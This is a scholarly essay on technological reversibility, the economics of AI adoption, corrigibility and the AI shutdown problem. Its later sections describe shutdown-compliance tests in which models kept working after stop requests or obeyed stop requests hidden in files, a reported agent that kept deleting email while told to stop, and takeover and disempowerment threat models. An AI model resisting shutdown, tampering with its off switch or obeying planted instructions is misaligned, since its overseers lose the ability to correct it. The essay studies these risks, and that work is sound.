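N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, h and g are their growth rates, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the believed probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses from then on, which is its old output plus the amount by which damage (δ times new output) exceeds new output.

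In their example, they set the chance of a disaster at 20%, its expected arrival at 20 years if it is coming, and the chance of getting stuck at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because damage grows along with capability, and because the output lost to a short delay is small compared with everything people expect to come later. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

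The example is more cautious than it first seems, because Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years in the slower case or nine in the faster one. This is partly because both technologies start at the same quality, so there is nothing to gain from switching at first. The 40 and 60 years illustrate how the model behaves and are not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman also urge caution in interpreting their conclusions.

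In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax equal to the expected damage they don't bear would correct this, but the rate may have to differ by sector. Banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough is a simpler rule that also improves on leaving firms alone.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about the danger just as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use AI in the world. People are then more likely to see the harm if AI is used more widely.

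Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. People think there is a 40% chance of harm, and they value the next period at 0.9 of this one. A single period of adoption then loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2), so if they couldn't learn from it, they should not adopt. But if they can withdraw, they learn from full adoption whether AI is safe, and there is a 60% chance that it is and they get the benefit in the next period too. The expected total is then −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34, so being able to reverse the decision gives them a reason to adopt everywhere immediately.

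Gans finds that when people can't withdraw, learning by doing pushes them towards partial adoption. People who put the chance of harm at 30% would adopt fully if they could learn nothing, but with learning by doing they should adopt only about 59% in the first period. At 35%, they would stay out if they could learn nothing, but should adopt about 46% to find out whether the harm is real. (These figures are calculated from his expected payoffs because the January 2024 manuscript prints at least one threshold with the wrong sign.) With lab learning, irreversibility never speeds up adoption.

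Both kinds of learning exist, so choosing between the models is partly a factual question. Gans thinks laboratories work well when conditions inside resemble those outside, as with medicines and building materials, and less well when the harm depends on how people react. Laboratory tests may show that a tutoring program makes cheating easier without showing how schools will adapt to it. But his model assumes that people who learn by doing see a signal by the end of the first period and can act on it in the second, whereas Wiener worried that the signal might come after all the damage was done.

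*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a single firm that can deploy AI, run a pilot, or wait. A pilot costs a limited sum and, unlike waiting, shows the firm something about its own work. The only irreversible thing in the model is the money the firm spends on deployment, so a firm could follow the model perfectly and still do permanent harm to others. The paper repeats a useful warning from earlier work on such options, that a later choice counts as an option only if the right to make it is credible and the possible loss is bounded. A company that says it can always withdraw its system should meet both conditions before it relies on the 90 in the table.

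### The cost of delay

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. Gans cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. The figure doesn't measure harm to patients, but it suggests that even the prospect of regulation can hold back useful work.

The option argument already counts this cost as the 10 that the company gives up by waiting. If the 10 were 70, deploying at once would earn 90 on average, and waiting would not be worthwhile even if the company were certain to learn the answer. Delay might also reduce later earnings, for example if a rival deploys first. If it cut the later gain from 100 to 80, waiting would be worth 4 + 60q, and q would have to exceed 0.43 instead of 0.17. So the argument does not justify a general presumption in favour of waiting, and people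 who use it have to say how much the delay costs and what they expect to learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman's claim that a short delay matters little is open to criticism. They add up output for a single representative household that lives forever, so a benefit that arrives ten years late is only somewhat smaller, whereas a person who dies in the meantime loses it altogether. Their model partly addresses this criticism because the delay is not equal across sectors. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage adopt the technology first, and most of the delay falls on the sectors where the damage would be greatest.

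Urgent problems pose a similar difficulty for Collingridge's view. Croy says it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility in order to move faster, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Genus and Stirling raise the same doubt about climate change, which seems to need large changes quickly, whereas Collingridge wanted people to avoid decisions that they can't take in small steps. They reply that small steps can add up to a large change but concede that the tension remains.

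### Where the economic result fails

Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that people should commit themselves less now if they expect to learn more later, which economists call the irreversibility effect. It holds when the choice is all or nothing, or when each additional unit of development adds the same benefit. It may not hold when people can choose how much to develop and each additional unit adds less benefit than the last. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a sufficient condition for the effect. In some problems that don't meet this condition, people should commit more now if they expect to learn more later.

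Saving money, for example, keeps open choices that spending it would close. Someone who will soon know much more about how to invest can expect to get more out of his savings, which is a reason to save more. But he can also expect to be richer, and if he dislikes large differences in spending from year to year, he may reasonably spend more today. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* confirms that the irreversibility effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. It also argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, in particular whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility.

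That last condition seems likely to hold for many decisions about AI, because a warning is little use to somebody who can no longer withdraw. But these results assume that information arrives whatever people do. Gans's cautious planners, who adopt irreversibly because they can't learn any other way, are a different kind of exception, and probably a more important one for AI.

### Judging reversibility in advance

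Croy's main objection is that Collingridge's approach requires the foresight he says nobody has. Flexibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to buy. In 1908 nobody could have estimated how much harm air pollution from cars would do, or what it would cost to monitor. Mistakes are certain to happen, but they may be trivial. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so it makes no sense to maximise the number of options. People also can't tell which options they will want unless they can predict to some degree.

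Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with the world. For example, an engineer can see that a dam takes ten years to build and has no other use without knowing how it will affect the river. People can therefore work out which of two designs is easier to abandon, but not how much extra they should pay for it.

They do need a prediction for that, but a rough one may be enough. In the example, the power to withdraw saves 300 whenever the system is harmful, so it is worth 300 times the probability of harm. If it costs 20, the company should buy it when that probability is above 1 in 15, without having to know whether the true figure is 10% or 30%. If the power to withdraw is free, the company should take it even in complete ignorance, although Croy says that people in that position might as well choose at random.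 Croy's own proposal is more moderate than Collingridge's. He would make sure that some of the alternatives under development are easy to correct, but would not require this of every technology. Gans similarly argues for public funding of several AI designs, because people may otherwise have nothing to switch to by the time the leading design proves harmful.

Collingridge's signs of inflexibility have a weakness when applied to software. A program can be small and cheap, and its maker can often change it in a day, so by his list it is about as flexible as a technology can be. But the list measures how easily people can change a technology, and the technology's effects may be much harder to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools have adopted language models, it may be impossible to roll back their use, even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

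## The view that machines can be built to accept correction

Collingridge called a decision corrigible if people could correct it quickly and cheaply. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the word to AI systems. By their definition, a system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even when its goal gives it a reason to resist. It has to do at least four things:

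1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or creates new systems.

In 1961 Wiener assumed that the off switch would work, but doubted that anyone would know when to press it. Corrigibility researchers mostly assume that someone will press the switch, and study whether the system will let it work. People need to know when to press the switch and need the system to comply, so a complete solution to one problem would leave the other unsolved.

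### Why a system might resist

In this research, a system has a goal if it picks whichever action scores highest on some measure, called its utility function. Such a system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. The machine fails if somebody switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch would help it fetch the coffee.

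*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a mathematical version of the argument, which treats shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. Suppose a system can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and each state gets a random value. Shutdown will have the highest value only one time in ten. The more options the system has, the more unusual its values must be for shutdown to rank highest.

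*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a related theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent people from pressing it, or press it itself. Under Thornley's six assumptions, the agent will prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers the future it expects when the button is not pressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers the future it expects when the button is pressed. The most disputable assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them.

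Thorstad thinks this shows less than it seems to. His dog would rather eat something foul off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to, because the dog's preferences depend partly on what it has been asked to do. A request is also evidence, so an agent that learns that people urgently want to stop it should think it more likely that carrying on would be disastrous. He also objects to the random values, because trained systems apply what they have learned to similar cases. A system that has honoured many requests to stop will probably honour an unfamiliar one.

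These are good objections to the claim that AI systems will resist shutdown by default. They apply better to today's models, which developers train heavily on human instructions, than to the coffee machine. But both the dog and the agent respond to a request, and somebody has to notice the danger before making one. If nobody does, Thorstad's agent gets no new evidence and continues what it was doing.

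### Paying a system to be indifferent

An obvious remedy is to make shutdown worth something to the system. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10, people are equally likely to press the shutdown button or not, and the system can ensure either outcome by taking actions that reduce its total value by 1. If shutdown is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and blocking it is worth 9. If shutdown is worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 on average and getting somebody to press it is worth 19. Soares and colleagues point out that the second case may be very dangerous, because the system could deliberately do harm to make people press the button. The system gains nothing from either kind of interference only if shutdown is worth 10 or close to it.

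The value of the remaining work changes as the system runs, so a fixed reward soon becomes too large or too small. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward. If people press the button, the system gets the reward it would have expected if they hadn't. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the system only what it would expect once it has reached the point where people press the button. If things have already gone badly by then, the reward is small, so the system still has a reason to avoid such points.

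A more careful version can give the system a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it does nothing, its expected score is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. Because the system is credited with that score when the button is pressed, it gets 10 for tails as well, and building the arm raises its expected score from 5 to 10. In effect, the system treats a plan to shut down after bad luck as if it prevented the bad luck. If it couldn't reach its own button, it might commit itself to destructive acts after every bad outcome so that people would press the button for it.

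The payment also removes the system's incentive to do some things that people need it to do. Suppose it writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machinery obeys a stop command, because the payment makes up for whatever goes wrong in a shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) adds that such a system has no incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown, or to make sure that the instructions it receives are correct. A later variant, causal indifference, handles the equipment and the building-site machinery better.

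### Interruptions during learning

A system that learns by trial and error raises a different problem, because people may have to interrupt it many times while it learns. Suppose people stop a cleaning robot whenever it gets close to the stairs. It gets less cleaning done there, so it may learn to avoid being stopped. At worst, it may learn to disable its stop button, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes in describing *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong.

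Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as something that temporarily forces the robot to behave differently. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that they showed some learning methods still find the best behaviour, as if nobody had interfered, as long as there are limits on how often people interrupt. These methods are "off-policy", meaning they value a situation by the best action available there rather than the action the robot actually took. If somebody stops the robot at the stairs, it therefore doesn't learn to value the stairs less because of the interruption.

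This keeps people's interruptions from spoiling what the robot learns, but the robot also learns nothing from them. If the stairs really are dangerous, people have to stop the robot in time on every visit or change its reward.

### Newer designs

Thornley proposes removing the preference that causes the problem in his theorem. His agents have preferences only between futures of the same length, so they have no reason to give anything up for a longer one. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents this way in grid worlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares collecting coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible run length, and it is highest when the agent makes all lengths equally likely. Usefulness is the share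 of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that agents that are neutral about how long they run give up too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 9 in a long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button that gives it the long run and collects 9. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5, yet both score a perfect 1 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness". The neutral agent loses the most when more time would be most valuable, which is also when an ordinary agent has the strongest reason to resist shutdown. It may therefore be difficult to remove the danger and keep the performance.

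Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose another design, in which a system's only final goal is to be shut down. Conitzer develops the idea by adding a useful task as a second goal. People would make the shutdown switch hard to reach, so a weak system would do the task instead, but a system that became dangerously capable would reach the switch and stop. This is one of the few designs that bear directly on Wiener's problem, since no person has to recognise the danger before the system stops. But it works only if what makes a system dangerous also enables it to reach the switch, so it would not have stopped Wiener's bottle factory. Conitzer also worries that people would restart the system and make shutdown harder, or would come to depend on it so heavily that its shutdown would itself be a disaster.

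*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for turning any goal into one that accepts updates. It claims to meet four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. The remaining requirement is that any new systems the agent creates should also obey shutdown commands, which the paper claims to address with an extension. *The Law of Stop* discusses a proposal by Alessio Benavoli and others (December 2025) that ranks goals strictly, so that no amount of a lower goal can outweigh a higher one. The proposal works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state. *The Law of Stop* concludes that where nobody can guarantee a stop from inside an agent, regulators should rely on permissions that limit in advance what the agent can do, and on outside controls that don't need its cooperation.

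### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give a system a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for that person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits for a person who judges perfectly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. By the robot's own measure, having the off switch is therefore worth 6 more than acting at once. With such a person, the robot always gains by waiting, unless it is certain whether the action is good or bad.

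People make mistakes, though. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e. This is more than 1 only if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. The limit is much lower when the robot is more confident. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the action being good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it should wait only if the person is wrong less than 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

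For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula for the gain from waiting:

gain = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, averaged over the robot's beliefs, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is more uncertain or her judgement is better, and less reason when it has a strong opinion about the action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the person is imperfect, a robot with no uncertainty will disable the switch. A designer can't simply make the robot doubt everything, because a robot that underrates its own knowledge gets less done.

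The result has other conditions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated, so an overconfident robot may not defer even to a person who judges well. The person must also be the robot's only source of information about what is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what is best from them, and then decide what to do.

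The largest assumption is that the robot already aims at what is good for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls building such an aim a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues had warned that uncertainty does not help if people misstate the aim. They imagine a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure which drug produces the most satisfaction, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

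### Adding time to the game

The off-switch game gives the person as long as she needs. Suppose instead that she understands the proposal in time only with probability q, and that the action otherwise goes ahead. With perfect judgement whenever she does understand, waiting is worth

7q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 6q

If waiting also reduces the payoff by c, it is worthwhile only when 6q is greater than c. A delay that reduces the payoff by 1 is worthwhile if she understands in time in more than one case in six, and a delay that reduces it by 3 requires more than one case in two. If q is zero, waiting gains nothing, no matter how readily the robot accepts correction.

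Building a machine that accepts correction therefore does not by itself answer Wiener's concern. The machine will not block the switch, but the person still needs just as long to work out whether to press it. A system could meet all four of Soares and colleagues' conditions and still do irreversible harm while its operators were trying to understand it. Conitzer similarly argues that a machine's acceptance of shutdown helps only if people can judge when shutdown is needed and then act on that judgement. They may be tempted to keep the system running for its benefits.

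The faster a system acts, the lower q is. If it takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person can judge 20, she has a 2% chance of reviewing any particular action. Referring every action to her is then worth only 0.12 per action, so it is not worthwhile if the delay loses more than that. Referring only the 20 actions with the most at stake each hour would be much better, but the system would have to be able to identify them.

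Designers can also change what happens when the person doesn't answer in time. If the system drops the action, waiting is worth 7q, which is less than the 1 + 6q it is worth if the system goes ahead, because the action is good on average. But suppose the bad outcome is −200 instead of −20. If the system goes ahead without an answer, waiting is then worth 60q − 53, which is positive only if q is above 0.88. If it drops the action, waiting is never worth less than 0. A system that had the correct figure would hold back anyway, so the rule matters when the system underestimates the loss as 20. Where an action might do severe and permanent harm, silence should therefore probably count as a refusal, even though the system can then act only as fast as people respond.

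### Avoiding irreversible actions and volunteering information

A supporter of corrigibility could reply that a really cooperative machine would do more than wait. It could avoid irreversible actions, which would give people more time to intervene, and it could tell them what they need to know, which would help them correct it faster. *Corrigibility Transformation* credits Carey and Everitt (2023) with two similar requirements. The system should keep a person well enough informed to ask for shutdown when it would help, and the shutdown itself should do no harm.

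A duty to inform addresses the problem in Wiener's comparison with ataxia better than an obedient off switch does, because the machine would give the operator the missing signals. But the operator also has to understand them in time. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that overriding a powerful AI system must not require abilities that the people overriding it lack. An honest report that takes a week to read doesn't meet that test if the harm will occur in an hour. A short warning might, but the operator would then have to trust the machine to have selected the important information.

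Programmers can try to make a system avoid irreversible actions by lowering its score for side effects. Reachability measures penalise an action if it leaves the system unable to reach situations it could have reached before. The penalty is small for moving a vase and larger for breaking it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a penalty for changes in how well the system could pursue a set of other goals. Disabling an off switch should bring a large penalty, because it greatly increases what the system could do later.

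A simple version of this penalty compares each action with doing nothing for one step, so it can miss delayed effects. In one example, the system will shut down unless it disables its switch within the first two steps. The only other goal counts how long it stays on, with each later step worth γ times the one before. Disabling the switch at the first step should incur a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99, but the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. This happens because a system that idles for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so idling seems to leave it almost as able to stay on. Looking further ahead corrects the penalty, but requires a model that can predict what will happen.

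All measures that penalise a system for its effects are limited, because they can't penalise an effect that the system's model leaves out. A system that modelled only engine performance would have incurred no penalty for adding lead to petrol. Wiener made the same objection to failsafe devices.

The measures may also assess the wrong kind of reversibility. They usually assess what the system could still bring about, but people need to know what they could undo without it. Suppose a system encrypts a company's files and holds the only key. By its measure, this is reversible because it can decrypt the files at any time. But the company can no longer correct the system by switching it off without losing the files.

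Soares and colleagues object to penalties more generally. If the rest of the goal still rewards something harmful, a penalty gives the system a reason to search for harmful actions that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A very large penalty would leave fewer such actions to find, but it would also block useful irreversible actions, such as a surgeon's cut. Conitzer's more modest view, that these techniques complement other safety measures, seems about right.

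### What shutdown tests have found

These arguments mostly concern idealised agents, but researchers have also tested whether current AI models stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents and developers working on computing tasks, then had models respond from that point. Combining 150 tasks or sessions, six requests, ten positions in each recording and seven models gave 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse, and could first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

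The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two standard sets of computing tasks, and in 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Four of the seven models stayed at or below 1.1% in every setting, but rates for some of the others varied greatly. Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, so a good result on one kind of work is weak evidence of a good result on another.

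In a separate experiment, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid requests to stop in files and query results that the model read during its task. Here stopping was the mistake, since the request did not come from the operator. The results on Terminal-Bench were as follows:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped by a hidden request |
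|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, models that obeyed their operator more readily also tended to obey strangers. A system that accepts correction from anybody is also unsafe, since an attacker could use a fake request to stop it when people depend on it. The check is easy to add, and it lowered non-compliance for every model on at least one of the two sets of tasks.

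The remaining failures are harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant answers described the request as suspicious. In the developer sessions, about a quarter of the non-compliant answers put the task first, and 60.8% came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. But in 18.5%, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake with the controls than resistance. The reasons a model gives also may not be the real causes of its behaviour.

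The same dispute surrounds an earlier test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad reports. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down, and counted how many models went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly what the models should do, or why people wanted to shut them down.

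Thorstad concludes that the models were mostly following the instruction to finish their task, and that a single test involving no serious harm shows little about catastrophes. He is probably right about the motive, but the motive matters less for Wiener's question, because an agent that misunderstands an order to stop does as much damage in the next minute as one that resists it. Clear instructions also take time to write, and someone facing an emergency may manage only the word "stop". In the developer sessions in *ShutdownMod*, the plainest of the six requests, which told the agent to stop and not continue, had the highest failure rate, at 2.7%. Outside the laboratory, one AI agent kept deleting email while its user was messaging it to stop.

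Both tests measure whether a model complies, not whether an operator could have stopped it from outside. In the main part of *ShutdownMod*, the models on the two standard sets of tasks responded to a recording, and nobody carried out their commands. But the tests suggest that supervisors should not wait for an open refusal. When there was no signature check, in 77% of the non-compliant answers the model carried on working without saying that it would postpone or refuse.

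### Stopping is not enough

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under the principle of interruptibility, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. Developers should put those controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that shutdown doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

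Soares and colleagues recommended a different strategy. They thought it unwise to build a system that has a reason to resist and then rely on restraining it, because a system smarter than people might find a way around the restraints. But for agents that people can still contain, outside controls have the advantage of working even when the agent misunderstands the order. The two strategies can be used together, and an agent with no reason to resist would also be easier to contain.

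The companion report also recommends a range of responses, from slowing an agent down to isolating it and finally shutting it off. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, likewise argues for interventions that let a system resume afterwards. His example is a driver who pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children walks past. People need less evidence to justify a pause that disrupts little, which helps with Wiener's question of when to use the switch. If a harm would be five times as bad as a full shutdown, shutting down is worthwhile only when the harm is more than 20% likely. If the same harm would be 100 times as bad as a pause that also prevents it, pausing is worthwhile at any likelihood above 1%.

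Reversal is the most demanding part of the principle. Soares and colleagues had noticed that if a system is constructing a building, halting every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down would require parts of the system to keep running for hours or days. Under the companion report, whoever controls the agent's working environment is responsible for undoing its effects as well as halting it. The report also describes tools that group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together.

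Such tools can restore a file if somebody kept a copy, but they can't make a person forget a message. The companion report acknowledges that some actions are irreversible. Under a separate principle, people should make decisions at set points, chosen partly by how reversible the next action is. For irreversible actions, the person has to understand the proposal before the agent goes ahead, so the outcome again depends on q.

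## Could one failure end the chance to correct?

The answers to Wiener so far mostly depend on people surviving a mistake with enough power left to correct the next one. That is impossible if the first serious mistake kills them or takes away their power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI to produce a mistake of this kind. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and Soares was the lead author of *Corrigibility*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to have time to notice and correct failures, as they have with earlier technologies.

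### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Yudkowsky summarized the main argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Engineers normally learn from a failure and build a better version, but if a system can overpower people and turns against them, nobody will be left to do that.

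*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, divides the development of AI into two periods. Before, no AI can kill everyone, so people can test their methods and survive the failures. After, some AI could kill everyone if it preferred to, so the methods have to work even though people can no longer test them safely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a good dictator of the country. Bob's good behaviour would show very little, because the townspeople are watching him and can still remove him.

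Researchers could test a weaker AI by fooling it into believing that it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this only tests AIs that are dumb enough to be fooled, and that an AI that has been told about a weapon is in a different situation from one that has built it. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings to predict what it would do with real power. But the prediction would rest on a theory that nobody had tested under those conditions, and the AI might change a lot as it became more capable.

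A single failure can end the chance to correct a system even if it was built to accept corrections. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates this with the Viking 1 lander, whose software NASA's engineers could update by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a fix. NASA's engineers could still do better with the next lander, but Yudkowsky fears that a similar failure with artificial superintelligence would leave no one to try again.

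A participant in the online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay defines a critical try as one that is likely to prevent any further attempts. An asteroid heading for Earth is more like an ordinary deadline, because people who see it early enough can launch one mission, watch it miss and launch another. Wiener's argument about timing fits the asteroid well. When a critical try fails, however, the failure itself prevents people from correcting that mistake or any later one.

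The word "first" is slightly misleading, because people could get the first superintelligence right and fail with a later one. If they launched 50 superintelligences, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal failure, their chance of surviving all of them would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. But the risks might not be independent, since a safe early system could help people make the later ones safer.

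### Losing control before anything visibly goes wrong

A catastrophe may also become unavoidable some time before it happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued this in a 2020 essay, *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*. He thought the important date was what he called the point of no return, when people can no longer reduce the risk by much.

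The driver in the earlier example passes his point of no return nearly four seconds before he hits the wall, and before he has seen it. Similarly, a company might publish a dangerous AI model that anyone can copy, and people might first use it to do serious harm a year later. The company could have prevented the harm the day before publication but not the day after, though the two days would have looked the same.

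Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason to act before damage is visible. But it is difficult to apply, because nobody can observe a point of no return directly. People may agree on every fact about the present and still disagree about whether that point has already passed or is decades away.

Both arguments so far involve an AI that does something catastrophic. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence without any such event. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over more of this, the people who run companies and states have less reason to care what everyone else wants. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, depends less on its citizens' consent. The changes also reinforce each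 other, since people with less economic power have less political power to protect themselves.

The ability to correct AI can also disappear gradually, and then a faster alarm would not help. Suppose that each year institutions hand over to AI 10% of the decisions that people still make. After ten years people would make 35% of the original decisions, and after twenty years 12%. People could reverse any single year's change fairly easily, but after twenty years hardly anyone might remember how to do the work. This is Collingridge's entrenchment, except that people lose the ability to make corrections as well as the chance to make them easily.

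Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Disempowered people might be alive and even prosperous, but have no meaningful influence over the future and no realistic way to regain it. They add that handing over decisions doesn't by itself lead to this outcome, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI, an alternative to it, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

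Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition discourages people from using those powers. A company that takes decisions back from AI may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fall behind its rivals. This argument is convincing for a single company, but less so for a law that applies to every company at once. It is more convincing for countries, because no government can make such a law for all of them.

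### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

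Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI with people using AI, and doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than those people.

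Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people can't keep a superintelligent system from gaining power, so they care most about whether it has the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely, but want to limit its power through ordinary engineering methods, such as auditing and monitoring a system, giving it access only to what its task requires, and installing rules that stop it automatically when it passes a safety limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

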